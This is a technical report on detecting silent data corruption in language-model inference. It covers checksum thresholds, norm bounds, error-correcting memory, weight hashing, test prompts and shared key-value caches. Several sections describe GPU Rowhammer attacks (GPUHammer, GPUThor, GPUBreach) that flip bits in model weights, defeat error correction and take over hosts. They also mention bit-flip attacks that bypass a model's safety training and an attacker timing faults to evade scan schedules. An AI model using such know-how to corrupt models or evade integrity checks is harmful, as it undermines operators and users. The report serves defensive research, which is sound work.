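V-ABFT also estimates typical rather than worst-case rounding, using statistics of the matrices it is checking. When the entries average zero, the main term of its threshold for one row is

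0.008 × 2.5 × √N × σ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_K²)

where N is the number of entries in the row of the product, σ is the standard deviation of the matching row of A, and σ₁ to σ_K are the standard deviations of the rows of B. The factor 2.5 is a safety margin.

To save time, V-ABFT uses an upper bound on the standard deviations instead of computing them exactly. The bound comes from the fact that a variance is never larger than (maximum − mean) × (mean − minimum). For numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1, this product is 1, while the true variance is 1/3, so the threshold is higher than necessary. In Gao and colleagues' bfloat16 tests, the threshold was 48 to 158 times the actual rounding difference, compared with 300 to 4,233 times for an earlier method, A-ABFT. V-ABFT raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials per configuration, although that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of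 up to 30 per million.

### Calibrating on fault-free runs

Khosla took a more direct route, measuring how far the two sides differ without faults and setting the threshold from those measurements. The residual for row i is

rᵢ = |sum of row i of C − its checksum| / sᵢ

where sᵢ is what the checksum would be if every entry of A and B were positive. An earlier version divided by the ordinary signed total. Positive and negative entries can cancel and leave a total close to zero, which makes the residual huge without any fault. The largest fault-free residual was then 389 times the median. Dividing by sᵢ avoids this, and a fault in C cannot affect sᵢ because the detector computes it from A and B. The detector does its own arithmetic in 64-bit precision, so it adds almost no rounding error.

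The test used 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of random numbers between −1 and 1 on a Tesla T4, an NVIDIA GPU. Khosla wanted at most one false alarm per million multiplications. Each multiplication has 4,096 rows that could raise one, so the rate per row has to be about

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(1/4096) ≈ 2.44 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one in 4.1 billion. He collected about 80 million residuals from nearly 20,000 fault-free multiplications. Observing such a rare event directly would take at least fifty times as many, so he had to extrapolate.

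He took the largest 1% of the residuals, those above 1.39 × 10⁻⁶, and fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model of how quickly extreme values become rarer. With t in millionths, the fitted curve works out at approximately

P(r > t) = 0.01 × ((3.74 − t) / 2.35)^12.8

With t in units of 10⁻⁶, the fitted probability that a residual exceeds t is 1% at t = 1.39 and falls to zero at t = 3.74, which the fit treats as the largest possible residual. The probability reaches the target of 2.44 × 10⁻¹⁰ at about t = 3.14, so the threshold is 3.14 × 10⁻⁶.

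The calculation assumes the rows are independent. Khosla tested this by counting how many rows of each multiplication fell in the top 1%. The variance of the count was 39.93, close to the 40.55 expected for independent rows. The test does not cover the far tail, where the threshold lies.

The false-positive rate is less certain than the threshold. When Khosla fitted only the top 0.1% of residuals, he got a threshold of 3.34 × 10⁻⁶, which is 6% above the chosen one. He had decided beforehand to accept fits that agreed within a factor of two, but this far out in the tail, a 6% difference can change the false-positive rate about tenfold. The percentiles he reports match a normal distribution almost exactly, as expected when thousands of small rounding errors add up. If the match continues into the far tail, the chosen threshold gives about 24 false alarms per million multiplications, and the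 higher one gives 2.5. A rate of one per million would require a threshold of about 3.42 × 10⁻⁶.

One of Khosla's own measurements also suggests that the threshold is too low. In a pilot run of 2,000 fault-free multiplications, the largest residual was 3.25 × 10⁻⁶, which would have raised a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate were really one per million multiplications, a run of that size would have only a 0.2% chance of producing a false alarm. Raising the threshold by about 10% would probably fix the problem and reduce coverage only slightly.

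### Which flips the calibrated check catches

On the scale of the matrices, the entries of the product typically have a magnitude of about 21, and rounding typically changes a row sum by about 2.3. The threshold corresponds to a change of about 13, so the check detects a bit flip only if it changes an entry by roughly that much or more.

Khosla flipped one, two or four bits in the finished product. Each cell gives the number of detections in 200 trials.

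| Bits flipped | One flip | Two flips | Four flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four high exponent bits | 166 | 193 | 200 |
| Four low exponent bits | 138 | 179 | 196 |
| Sign | 156 | 189 | 200 |
| Four high mantissa bits | 10 | 17 | 24 |
| Three low mantissa bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In total, 304 of 400 single exponent flips were detected, or 76%. Khosla had set a target of 90% before collecting any data, and he reports the result as a failure.

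The size of the change explains most of this pattern. A sign flip changes an entry by twice its magnitude, so the check misses the flip when the magnitude is below about 6.6, as it is for roughly a quarter of the entries. Most entries in this matrix have a magnitude of at least 2, so their highest exponent bit is already 1, and flipping it reduces them to nearly zero instead of making them enormous. The check misses this change when the original magnitude was below about 13.

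For an entry between 16 and 32, the three low mantissa bits are worth 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, far below 13. Khosla concludes that more corruption in these bits makes no difference, but he tested at most four flips. About 27 errors of 0.5 in the same row and direction would add up to more than 13. Random flips rarely add up this way, and an attacker would make sure theirs did not, but a defect that affects a whole row might produce such errors.

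A programming error initially made the measured detection rates too low. A flip in the high exponent bits can produce an infinite or undefined value, which makes the residual infinite or undefined too. Khosla's analysis code compared the residual with the threshold and counted these cases as undetected, although they were the most obvious errors. For flips in high exponent bits, this bug lowered the measured rate in ten of the fifteen combinations of matrix size and flip count, by up to 14 percentage points. In one combination, it made four flips look harder to detect than two.

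A NaN residual, unlike an infinite one, never counts as exceeding the threshold. A detector can catch it without a separate test by raising an alarm unless the residual is less than or equal to the threshold.

These rates apply to one GPU model and to random matrices, with faults only in the output. Real activations include outliers, which change the rounding error and the size of the entries. Khosla warns against using the threshold on other hardware. It may not even carry over between two versions of his own software, because their results disagree for a reason he has not found. One version adds up the checksums in 32-bit precision and the other in 64-bit.

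### Long sums and wide rows

Khosla designed the study to show that faults are harder to detect when each entry is the sum of more products. He predicted that the check would catch more than 95% of sign flips when each entry summed K = 512 products and fewer than 70% at K = 8,192. It caught 79%, 75%, 73%, 81% and 77% at K = 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192, respectively, with no trend.

The prediction failed because the faults grow along with the noise. When the matrices are random, the entries of their product grow with the square root of K. The rounding error in storing an entry is proportional to its size, and so is the change that a sign flip causes. Quadrupling K therefore doubles both, and their ratio stays the same.

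The number of entries in a row, N, does matter, but Khosla kept it at 4,096 in every test. The total rounding error in the row sum grows with the square root of N, while a single wrong entry contributes the same error whatever the width, so faults are harder to detect in wider rows. In Gao and colleagues' tests with K fixed at 4,096, V-ABFT caught 39.86% of flips in the third-lowest exponent bit when the product was 128 × 256, and none when it was 4,096 × 4,096. It caught all or nearly all flips in the four highest exponent bits at both sizes.

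A designer can make a checksum more sensitive by splitting each row into blocks and checking each block separately. Splitting a row of 4,096 entries into sixteen blocks of 256 reduces the rounding noise in each sum by a factor of four but requires sixteen times as many checksums.

Another option is to check the result before the chip rounds it to bfloat16. Gao and colleagues estimate that this makes the check about 1,000 times finer, because the sums are still in 32-bit precision. But the designer then has to build the check into the GPU program that does the multiplication, and the check will miss any fault that occurs while the chip is rounding and storing the result.

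### Checksums on faulty production machines

Ma and colleagues tested a checksum on real defects, using 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent corruption. They trained the same model on each faulty server and on a healthy one. Their software gave identical results on all healthy servers, so any difference revealed an error. Twelve of the 15 faulty servers produced wrong values in the attention or feed-forward layers. On ten of these, fewer than one value in 5,000 was wrong, although some were off by factors of 100 or more.

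In a separate run, they added a checksum to every linear layer and used the classical threshold. They used 32-bit precision because the threshold is not valid in bfloat16. The check raised frequent alarms on only one server and few or none on the other 14.

Ma and colleagues suggest several reasons. The errors may have been too small to exceed the threshold, or they may have occurred outside the matrix multiplications. The checks also slowed the machines, and these defects seemed to cause fewer errors under a lighter load.

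A calibrated threshold might have avoided much of the failure. For random matrices like Khosla's, the classical rule in 32-bit precision raises an alarm only when a row sum is off by about 2,200, more than 150 times his threshold for bfloat16, even though 32-bit arithmetic has far less rounding error. The result also doesn't give a coverage figure, because there is no independent record of which errors occurred during the checksum run, and three of the servers had shown none in the earlier test. It is good evidence against the classical threshold but weaker evidence against checksums in general.

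Ma and colleagues conclude that recomputation is probably the more reliable method. They propose a spare copy of the model that repeats the work of one group of machines at each training step and compares the gradients.

### A limit on each output

A detector can also check whether each output is larger in magnitude than the inputs allow, instead of comparing sums. Each entry of a matrix product comes from multiplying a row of A by a column of B. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the magnitude of the result cannot exceed the length of the row times the length of the column, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For example, the row (3, 4) and the column (4, −3) both have length 5, so the magnitude of their product cannot exceed 25. The correct product is 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. The detector would catch a fault that changed this to 30 but miss one that changed it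 to 20.

In *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) compared this check with V-ABFT. To reduce computation, they used a single limit for each multiplication, equal to the length of the longest row times that of the longest column. They tested four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 mathematics and reading questions. In each run, they flipped the same bit in 1, 2, 64 or 256 outputs within a small patch of one layer's result, then recorded whether the generated text changed and whether the detector raised an alarm.

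On these models, the Cauchy–Schwarz check kept 99% of V-ABFT's ability to detect faults, but both methods missed some faults that changed the text, including flips in low mantissa bits. Neither raised a false alarm in any fault-free run. Checksums added about 6% to 13% to the running time, while the Cauchy–Schwarz check added less than 5%, and almost nothing on the two larger of the three models timed.

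The close match is surprising because the limits can differ widely. The table below applies each method's formula to random matrices like Khosla's, where a typical output is about 21.

| Method | What it measures | Raises an alarm above about |
|---|---|---|
| Khosla's calibrated threshold | Error in a row sum | 13 |
| V-ABFT | Error in a row sum | 140 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz limit | Size of one output | 1,400 |
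| Classical rule, 32-bit | Error in a row sum | 2,200 |
| Classical rule, bfloat16 | Error in a row sum | 140 million |

Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that V-ABFT's thresholds may be just as loose on the layers of real models. The kind of fault probably matters too, because flips in the upper exponent bits can make a number thousands of times larger or more, so they exceed either threshold. A calibrated threshold might catch many of the smaller errors that both methods missed, so it would be useful to repeat the comparison with one.

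The Cauchy–Schwarz check did much worse on the router of Mixtral-8x7B, where it kept only 55% of V-ABFT's detection ability. The router scores the model's eight specialised subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. Because the router has only eight outputs, a row sum contains little rounding noise and V-ABFT can use a low threshold, but the Cauchy–Schwarz limit does not become tighter when there are fewer outputs. Small errors also matter more in a router, because they can change which expert ranks first.

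### Thresholds based on harm

A designer can set the threshold by how much error the model can tolerate, rather than how much rounding can cause. Xue and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both do this.

In ApproxABFT, one threshold on the sum of the whole output matrix determines whether to start a repair, and a second determines which rows and columns need it. Xue and colleagues choose both thresholds and the block size separately for each layer. They use an automatic search that tries combinations under simulated faults to find the one that needs the least computation while keeping the classifier's accuracy above a target.

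When several errors overlap and the detector cannot work out the correct values, it sets the suspect entries to zero, which usually does less damage than leaving them wrong. Compared with a strict checksum that repairs every error it finds, the method needed 67.83% less computation for checks and repairs. It also tolerated about ten times as many bit flips.

A single sum cannot distinguish one large error from many small ones, although models react to them differently. Xie and colleagues therefore also count the errors, using the difference between the two sides for each column of the matrix. They add up these differences to get a total D, and then count the columns whose error has a base-2 logarithm above

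b − (a − 1) × log₂ D

where a and b are constants fitted to the model, and a is greater than 1. With invented values a = 2 and b = 20, a total of 4,096 (2¹²) gives a cutoff of 2⁸, so the detector counts columns that are off by more than 256. If the total doubles, the cutoff falls to 128. The chip repeats the multiplication only if the count exceeds another fitted limit.

They fitted these constants so that faults would raise perplexity by at most 0.3 or lower accuracy by at most half a percentage point. They then tested the method on a simulated chip at reduced voltage. In one of the more robust multiplications of OPT-1.3B, errors raised perplexity by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with it, and the chip used 23.11% less energy than with earlier methods. The two multiplications that feed into normalization tolerate very little error, so the saving for them was only about 3%.

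Both groups use integer arithmetic, which has no rounding noise, so they can set the threshold wherever the model's tolerance allows. In floating point, the threshold must also stay above the rounding noise. If the model tolerates errors much larger than the noise, the designer can choose any threshold between the two. If errors smaller than the noise can change the result, as probably happens in a router when two experts have nearly equal scores, no threshold can catch those errors without also flagging rounding noise. The designer then needs smaller blocks, a check before rounding, or a second computation.

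Tolerance is also difficult to measure, because rare errors can do serious damage. On one of the faulty servers that Ma and colleagues studied, only about two in a billion attention outputs were wrong, and the error was typically about as large as the output itself. Models fine-tuned on this server performed normally on four of six question sets but got every answer wrong on the other two. In at least one of these cases, the training loss jumped too near the end of the run for the model to recover. A threshold chosen to preserve average accuracy in a limited number of trials could easily miss a case like this.

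### How often false alarms occur in service

A language model with 32 layers and seven large weight multiplications in each layer performs 32 × 7 = 224 of them per pass. At 50 passes per second, that makes 11,200 checks per second. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, the expected time between false alarms is

1 / (11,200 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 89 seconds

or about 970 false alarms per day. A thousand such machines would produce about eleven per second. If the true rate is 24 per million, as the normal distribution suggests for Khosla's threshold, a single machine would raise a false alarm about every four seconds.

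The false-alarm rate also depends on how many rows each multiplication has. Khosla's target applies to 4,096 rows, but a model that generates text for one user processes one row at a time. With the same threshold and the per-row rate his target implies, false alarms would be 4,096 times rarer, about one every four days. An operator should calibrate for the batch sizes in use or state the rate per row.

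A small increase in the threshold can prevent most false alarms, because a normal distribution falls off so steeply. For Khosla's matrices, raising the threshold by about 16% would reduce false alarms from one every 89 seconds to one per day, while the expected coverage of single sign flips would fall from about 74% to 70%. Lowering the threshold would do little to help catch small errors, since even a threshold that caused constant false alarms would miss errors in the lowest mantissa bits.

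Whether one false alarm every 89 seconds is acceptable depends on what the alarm triggers. Repeating one multiplication in a million adds almost no computation, but taking a GPU out of service each time would be impractical. If the software always adds numbers in the same order, a healthy chip will round the same way on the repeat and produce the same large residual, which will trigger the alarm again. The detector should therefore compare the two products. Any difference between them means there was a fault. If they are identical, the cause was either rounding or a defect that repeats its mistake, and running the multiplication on another GPU can usually distinguish the two.

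## Checking weights and caches held in memory

Checking stored data doesn't require a threshold, unlike a checksum on a multiplication, where two correct calculations can round differently. Weights should stay exactly the same from when an operator loads the model until the next update, so a detector can compare them bit for bit with a clean reference, and any difference is a fault. A flip in the lowest mantissa bit, which Khosla's checksum never caught in the result of a multiplication, is as easy to detect in a stored weight as a flip in the highest exponent bit.

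The reference can be a hash instead of a full copy. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, which changes if even one bit of the data changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit fingerprint, so the chance that altered data matches by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. The detector should hash the raw bits instead of comparing the weights as numbers, because NaN never equals itself, while 0 and −0 count as equal although their bits differ. False alarms then come only from faults in the checker or from updates that nobody recorded.

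The same approach works for the key-value cache, since its entries do not change once the model has computed them. However, the reference hash is calculated from the computed entry, so an entry that was wrong from the start will pass every later check. Like error-correcting codes, a hash can detect errors in storage but not in arithmetic.

### Error-correcting codes

Error-correcting memory makes a similar check in hardware every time the chip reads data. A common code, SECDED (single-error-correct, double-error-detect), repairs one flipped bit in a small chunk of data and detects two flipped bits but can't repair them.

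A small version has seven numbered bits, four for data and three for checking, plus a parity bit. The memory sets the check bits so that the exclusive-or (XOR) of the position numbers of all the 1s is zero. It then sets the parity bit so that the total number of 1s is even. For example, a word with 1s in positions 3, 5 and 6 satisfies the first rule because 3 XOR 5 is 6 (in binary, 011 XOR 101 = 110) and 6 XOR 6 is 0. These are three 1s, so the parity bit must be 1.

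When bits flip, the exclusive-or changes from zero to the combination of the flipped positions, whatever the data was.

| Flipped positions | Exclusive-or | Number of 1s | Hardware's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Odd | Flips bit 5 back | Data repaired |
| 3 and 5 | 6 | Even | Reports an uncorrectable error | Data wrong, error reported |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 7 | Odd | Flips bit 7 | Four bits wrong, counted as a repair |

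The three flips in the last row look exactly like a single flip in position 7. The hardware therefore changes a correct bit, records a successful repair and passes the wrong data to the program. In longer codes, some triple flips point to a position that does not exist, and the hardware can report those.

NVIDIA has not published the error-correcting code used in its workstation GPUs. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred from the behaviour of an RTX A6000 that each 16 bytes of data have one byte of check bits. Eight check bits are too few for a full SECDED code, which needs nine to correct every single flip and detect every double flip in 128 data bits. If the inferred layout is right, the hardware must mistake some double flips for single ones, although Lin, Qu and colleagues report no example.

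The check bits take up about 6% of the memory. When these GPUs detect an uncorrectable error, they stop every running program and need a reset. They also retire the affected row and replace it with a spare. The memory is divided into independently operated banks with only eight spare rows each, so a ninth such error in the same bank marks the card as defective.

### Rowhammer reaches GPUs

Researchers had used Rowhammer against ordinary computer memory for a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated it on a GPU. Their attack, GPUHammer, flipped bits in the GDDR6 memory of an A6000. The attacker needed only to run ordinary programs on a GPU that they and the victim used in turns. One flipped bit in the victim's neural network reduced its accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

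Turning on error correction stopped the GPUHammer attack but slowed AI work by up to 10%. NVIDIA recommended turning it on in a July 2025 security notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that two cloud providers were still renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with error correction off by default.

Three more attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, became public in April 2026. They corrupt page tables, which record where each program's data is in physical memory, rather than corrupting a model directly. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* explains that GPUBreach lets an ordinary program read and write anywhere in GPU memory, and can then take over the host computer through bugs in NVIDIA's driver.

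Such access is a serious problem for software that checks weights, because an attacker who has it can rewrite any weight without flipping more bits. If the attacker also controls the host, they can replace the stored hashes or switch off the detector. A defender should therefore keep the references on a separate machine if possible, and treat unexplained memory errors as a possible break-in as well as a threat to the model's accuracy.

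GPUHammer and the April attacks worked only with error correction off, because they produced too few flips to overwhelm it. GPUThor, which Lin and colleagues published in August 2026, produces far more flips. The table compares the attacks with error correction off.

| Attack | GPU | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
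| GPUThor | A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |

### How more flips defeat error correction

Error correction fails only when several flips land in the same chunk. If n flips land at random among m chunks, the expected number of pairs that share a chunk is about

n² / (2m)

and the expected number of triples is about n³ / (6m²). Ten times as many flips therefore produce about a hundred times as many double flips and a thousand times as many triple flips.

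Each memory bank of an A6000 has about 8.4 million chunks of 16 bytes. GPUHammer found two flips per bank, and at that rate the formula predicts about 0.0001 double flips on the whole 48-gigabyte card. GPUThor found an average of 14,311 flips per bank, so the formula predicts about 49 double flips in the four banks that Lin and colleagues tested. They counted 53. For the A5000, the formula predicts about 270 double flips and 0.5 triple flips in four banks, and they counted 306 and 2. The close agreement suggests that the multiple flips are mostly coincidences among many single flips.

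Lin and colleagues made these counts with error correction off. They could turn it on only for the A6000, because they had rented the other three cards from a provider that did not allow it. With it on, they caused 94 uncorrectable errors in four banks of the A6000, about one per hour, and one triple flip that the hardware corrected to a wrong value without reporting an error.

Both kinds of error allowed them to take over the host. The silent one worked even when the host had enabled its IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can access. The reported errors worked only with the IOMMU off. They could be exploited because the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop running programs after it detected the problem, and in that time a program could still use the corrupted data.

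The delay also matters for ordinary faults. A model that makes 50 passes per second spends 20 milliseconds on each one, so it could finish a pass with a corrupted weight before the GPU stops. Software that has already received such a result should discard it when the error report arrives.

### Which memory is affected

Lin and colleagues also tried GPUThor on a gigabyte of memory in each of several other NVIDIA GPUs, and it did not cause bit flips on every card.

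| Memory type | Flips found | No flips found |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | RTX 3080 Mobile, A10, L4, L40 and RTX Ada workstation cards |
| GDDR6X | None | RTX 4090 |
| HBM2 | None | A30 |

These negative results are weak evidence of safety, because Lin and colleagues developed the attack for the four vulnerable cards, and other memory may need different access patterns. The results for NVIDIA's Ada generation are especially uncertain, because TechSpot reports that the University of North Carolina and Georgia Tech group that developed GDDRHammer found Ada GPUs with GDDR6 vulnerable too.

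NVIDIA says the same access patterns caused no flips in the GDDR6X and HBM2e memory tested (CyberInsider, 2026). The result for HBM (high-bandwidth memory) matters most for large models, because most data-centre GPUs use it. Nobody has shown GPUThor working on those GPUs. But Lin and colleagues point out that the A100 and later server GPUs still rely on error-correcting codes of about the same strength, so a triple flip could get past them if an attacker caused one.

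NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026, and OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, summarises it for its members. NVIDIA advises operators to keep error correction on but not rely on it alone, turn on the IOMMU, and review which users share a GPU. It also advises them to watch for corrected and uncorrected memory errors, unexpected resets and retired rows.

Watching corrected errors is probably the best of these ways to detect an attack in progress. The A5000 produced about 94,000 flips for every two triple flips, so an attacker searching for a silent error will usually cause thousands of corrected ones first. Watching retired rows is less useful because a silent error does not cause the GPU to retire a row.

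However, Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops increasing. With the most effective data pattern, the A5000 produced 3,584 flips per hour, so an attack that fast could reach this limit in about an hour. An operator should set the alarm to respond to an early rise and not assume that a steady count means the memory is healthy. The best time to catch an attacker is while they are searching for a suitable location, because they may need few further flips once they have found one.

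A stronger code would force an attacker to flip more bits, but it would take more memory and bandwidth. Lin and colleagues also recommend memory that counts how often a program accesses each row and refreshes the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Both changes require new hardware, so operators of existing cards have to add checks in software.

### Test prompts with known outputs

Hashing a model's weights requires reading all of them, which takes time when there are billions. But generating a token with most language models also requires reading nearly all the weights, so a detector can use the model's output as a fingerprint of the weights.

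*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) checks a model's weights with a fixed test prompt. Before deployment, the detector runs the prompt through the clean model and stores the numbers the model produces just before choosing the next token. In service, it runs the same prompt again and raises an alarm if any of those numbers has changed. The comparison can be exact only if the software adds numbers in the same order every time, so the test needs a fixed batch size and a separate reference for each type of GPU.

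The tests covered ten models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, with 500,000 random single-bit flips injected into each. Longer test prompts caught more flips but took longer to run. The table shows coverage for five of the models and the overhead of running the test once after each answer of up to 200 tokens.

| Model and number format | Coverage, 1-token test | Coverage, 200-token test | Overhead, 200-token test | Coverage, 1,000-token test | Overhead, 1,000-token test |
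|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32-bit | 47.6% | 96.6% | 7.7% | 98.9% | 28.9% |
| Phi 4 mini, 8-bit integer | 34.8% | 99.8% | 1.4% | 99.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen 2 7B, bfloat16 | 14.2% | 91.4% | 3.4% | 96.8% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, bfloat16 | 18.9% | 93.6% | 4.0% | 98.1% | 17.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, float16 | 24.3% | 91.1% | 1.0% | 97.7% | 3.5% |

With a one-token test, the overhead was about 0.5% for most models, as expected for one extra pass after every 200 tokens. Coverage is low because later rounding can remove the effect of a small weight change before it reaches the output. Each additional test token multiplies the weights by different activations, so a change that has no effect on the output for one token may affect it for another.

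The flips that LM-Fix missed were mostly in the lowest bits of a weight. Tahmasivand and colleagues call these flips safe because they found no meaningful effect on perplexity. That seems reasonable for random faults, but accepting missed flips gives up the main advantage of checking stored data, since a hash would have caught every one of them.

A test prompt also cannot reveal a fault in a weight it does not use. None of the ten models is a mixture-of-experts model like Mixtral. In such a model, one prompt may not use some of the experts, and flips in their weights would go undetected. The operator would have to use a set of prompts that together use every expert, or hash the experts separately.

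On the other hand, the test runs the model's arithmetic as well as reading its weights, so it can catch a persistent defect in an arithmetic unit that a hash would miss. It will catch a transient arithmetic fault only if the fault happens during the test.

Tahmasivand and colleagues also tested two published attacks that bypass a model's safety training by flipping 5 to 25 bits. LM-Fix detected every version they tested on Llama 3.2 3B. This is expected because several flips are easier to detect than one, and neither attack was designed to leave the test output unchanged.

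After an alarm, reloading the model is the simplest repair, but it can be slow on a small device with a poor connection. LM-Fix can instead reconstruct up to 50 wrong weights per layer from stored sums. It treats the bits of each weight as a whole number, which avoids rounding. Suppose three weights, read this way, are 5, 7 and 4. Before deployment, the system stores two sums:

5 + 7 + 4 = 16

5 + 2 × 7 + 3 × 4 = 31

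If a fault later corrupts the first two weights, the system can recover them by solving w₁ + w₂ = 12 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 19. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives w₂ = 7, so w₁ = 5. The stored sums take up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory, and the repair was more than 100 times faster than reloading. The repair does not remove the cause of the fault, so an attacker who flipped the bits once may be able to flip them again.

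### Shared key-value caches

The key-value cache needs a different method, because its contents depend on what users ask. Many requests to a service begin with the same text, such as the operator's instructions to the model. The serving program vLLM computes the cache entries for this shared text once, and all requests that begin with it use the same copy. vLLM stores the entries in blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and frequently used blocks can stay in memory indefinitely.

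Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, flipped one bit of a bfloat16 number in a shared KV-cache block in each of 2,400 trials on Qwen3-8B. Flips in the lowest mantissa bit changed the answers to about 20% of the requests that shared the block, and flips in the highest exponent bit changed about 92%.

For 13 of the 16 bit positions, the altered answers almost always remained fluent. In one example, the correct answer gave "Hydrogen" or "Helium" as possible labels for an atom, and the altered one gave "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen". A monitor that checks for repetition or nonsense would not detect such a change. The other three positions, all in the upper exponent, sometimes produced obviously broken text.

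In a separate test on two models, Yamamoto and Matsuura sent 100 requests one after another through each corrupted cache, and later requests were about as likely as earlier ones to get a changed answer. Requests that began differently were unaffected, so a service could appear to work normally overall while one group of users received altered answers.

One countermeasure for vLLM hashes each shared cache block with SHA-256 once the model has filled it, then checks the hash every time a new request reuses the block. If the hash has changed, vLLM discards the block and recomputes it. The check caught all 120 injected bit flips and raised no false alarms in 3,000 fault-free requests. SHA-256 is practically certain to detect a single bit flip, so these trials mainly show that the software hashes the right data at the right time.

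The check's overhead was too small to measure. The model generated 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, a difference that Yamamoto and Matsuura attribute to noise. But they sent one request at a time on a machine whose processor and GPU share memory. On an ordinary server, the software would have to copy each block, about 2.25 mebibytes for this model, from the GPU to the processor before hashing it. A shared text of 8,000 tokens fills 500 blocks, so each check would copy about 1.1 gibibytes. Hashing on the GPU would avoid the copying and probably be necessary in a busy service.

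Two gaps remain. If a bit flips before the software computes the first hash, the wrong value becomes part of the reference. If it flips after the check but before the GPU reads the block, only the requests already running use the wrong value, because the next request to reuse the block triggers another check.

The maintainers of vLLM declined to add the check because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments. Nobody has yet shown that an attacker can use Rowhammer to hit a chosen shared block; Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped the bits in software. However, a natural memory error could do the same damage, so an operator whose GPUs run without error correction has more reason to want the check.

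### The time between checks

Error-correcting memory checks data on every read, but a software scan checks it only at intervals. Suppose a detector scans all the weights every T seconds and each scan is very short. A fault that occurs at a random moment and stays in memory will be active for T/2 seconds on average before the next scan, and for T seconds at most. With a scan every ten minutes, the average is five minutes. A model that generates 50 tokens per second would produce 15,000 tokens with the wrong weight in that time.

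A scan misses any fault that disappears before the scan runs. If a fault lasts for d seconds, where d is less than the scan interval T, the chance that a scan catches it is d/T. With a ten-minute interval, a fault that lasts one minute has a 10% chance of detection. Faults can disappear without any action by an attacker. A corrupted value may exist only in fast on-chip memory until other data replaces it, or in a conversation's cache until the conversation ends.

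An attacker who knows the scan schedule can cause a fault just after a scan, so that it goes undetected for the full ten minutes instead of an average of five. If the attacker can also restore the original value before the next scan, the detector will never raise an alarm. Scanning at unpredictable times removes the advantage of knowing the schedule, although short faults still have a good chance of escaping detection.

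Shorter intervals between tests reduce the exposure, and a test like LM-Fix is fast enough to run often. On Llama 3.1 8B, the 200-token test added 4% overhead when it ran after every 200 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, that is a test of about 0.16 seconds every 4 seconds. Running it every ten minutes would reduce the overhead to about 0.03% but increase the average exposure from 2 seconds to 300.

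GPUThor produced about one Rowhammer flip per second on an A5000 with error correction off, so an attacker could corrupt a model many times between two scans ten minutes apart. Tahmasivand and colleagues' argument that longer intervals are also safe against Rowhammer is therefore out of date. It relied on GPUHammer, which needed about 30 hours per memory bank to produce a useful flip.

In its strictest mode, LM-Fix runs the test after the model has finished an answer but before the user receives it. If a weight changes while the model generates the answer and stays changed, LM-Fix can detect the fault, withhold the answer, repair the model and generate the answer again. This mode does not suit services that display text as it is generated, because the user has to wait for the complete answer.

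Such a service can record its answers and the times of its scans. When a scan fails, the operator knows that a lasting fault began after the last successful scan and can recompute the answers given since then. This works for answers that have not been used yet, such as a report that someone will read tomorrow, but it is too late if another program has already carried out an instruction.

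## Working out what detection costs

A checksum check needs very little arithmetic. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, half of them multiplications and half additions. To check the row sums of C = AB, the detector adds up the rows of B (n² operations), multiplies A by the result (2n²) and adds up the rows of C (n²). The check's share of the original work is therefore

4n² / 2n³ = 2/n

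or 0.05% when n is 4,096. Khosla also computes a scale for each row, which raises the count to about 7n², still less than 0.1%.

Measured slowdowns from checksums range from a few percent to more than 50%. Most of the difference comes from moving data and starting extra programs, which an operation count does not include.

### Why a small calculation takes so long

A GPU can only do arithmetic on data that has arrived from memory. The T4 GPU used in *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (Kosaian and Rashmi, 2021) can do 65 trillion float16 operations per second but move only 320 billion bytes per second to and from its main memory. At those peak rates, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, A and B, takes about 2.1 milliseconds, and reading one such matrix takes about 0.1 milliseconds. A detector that runs after the multiplication has to read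 A, B and their product C from memory, which adds about 0.3 milliseconds. This slows the multiplication by about 15%, roughly 300 times the slowdown estimated from the operation count.

GPU software also divides its work into kernels, programs that run one after another, and starting each one takes time. If starting a kernel takes 5 microseconds, an extra kernel adds 0.2% to the running time of the multiplication above, but 5% to that of a multiplication that takes 100 microseconds.

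Checks can also force the software to split up steps it normally merges. In the 8-bit networks that Hari and colleagues tested, a separate check needs the 32-bit results of a convolution instead of the final 8-bit outputs, so the GPU has to write four times as many bytes and then read them back.

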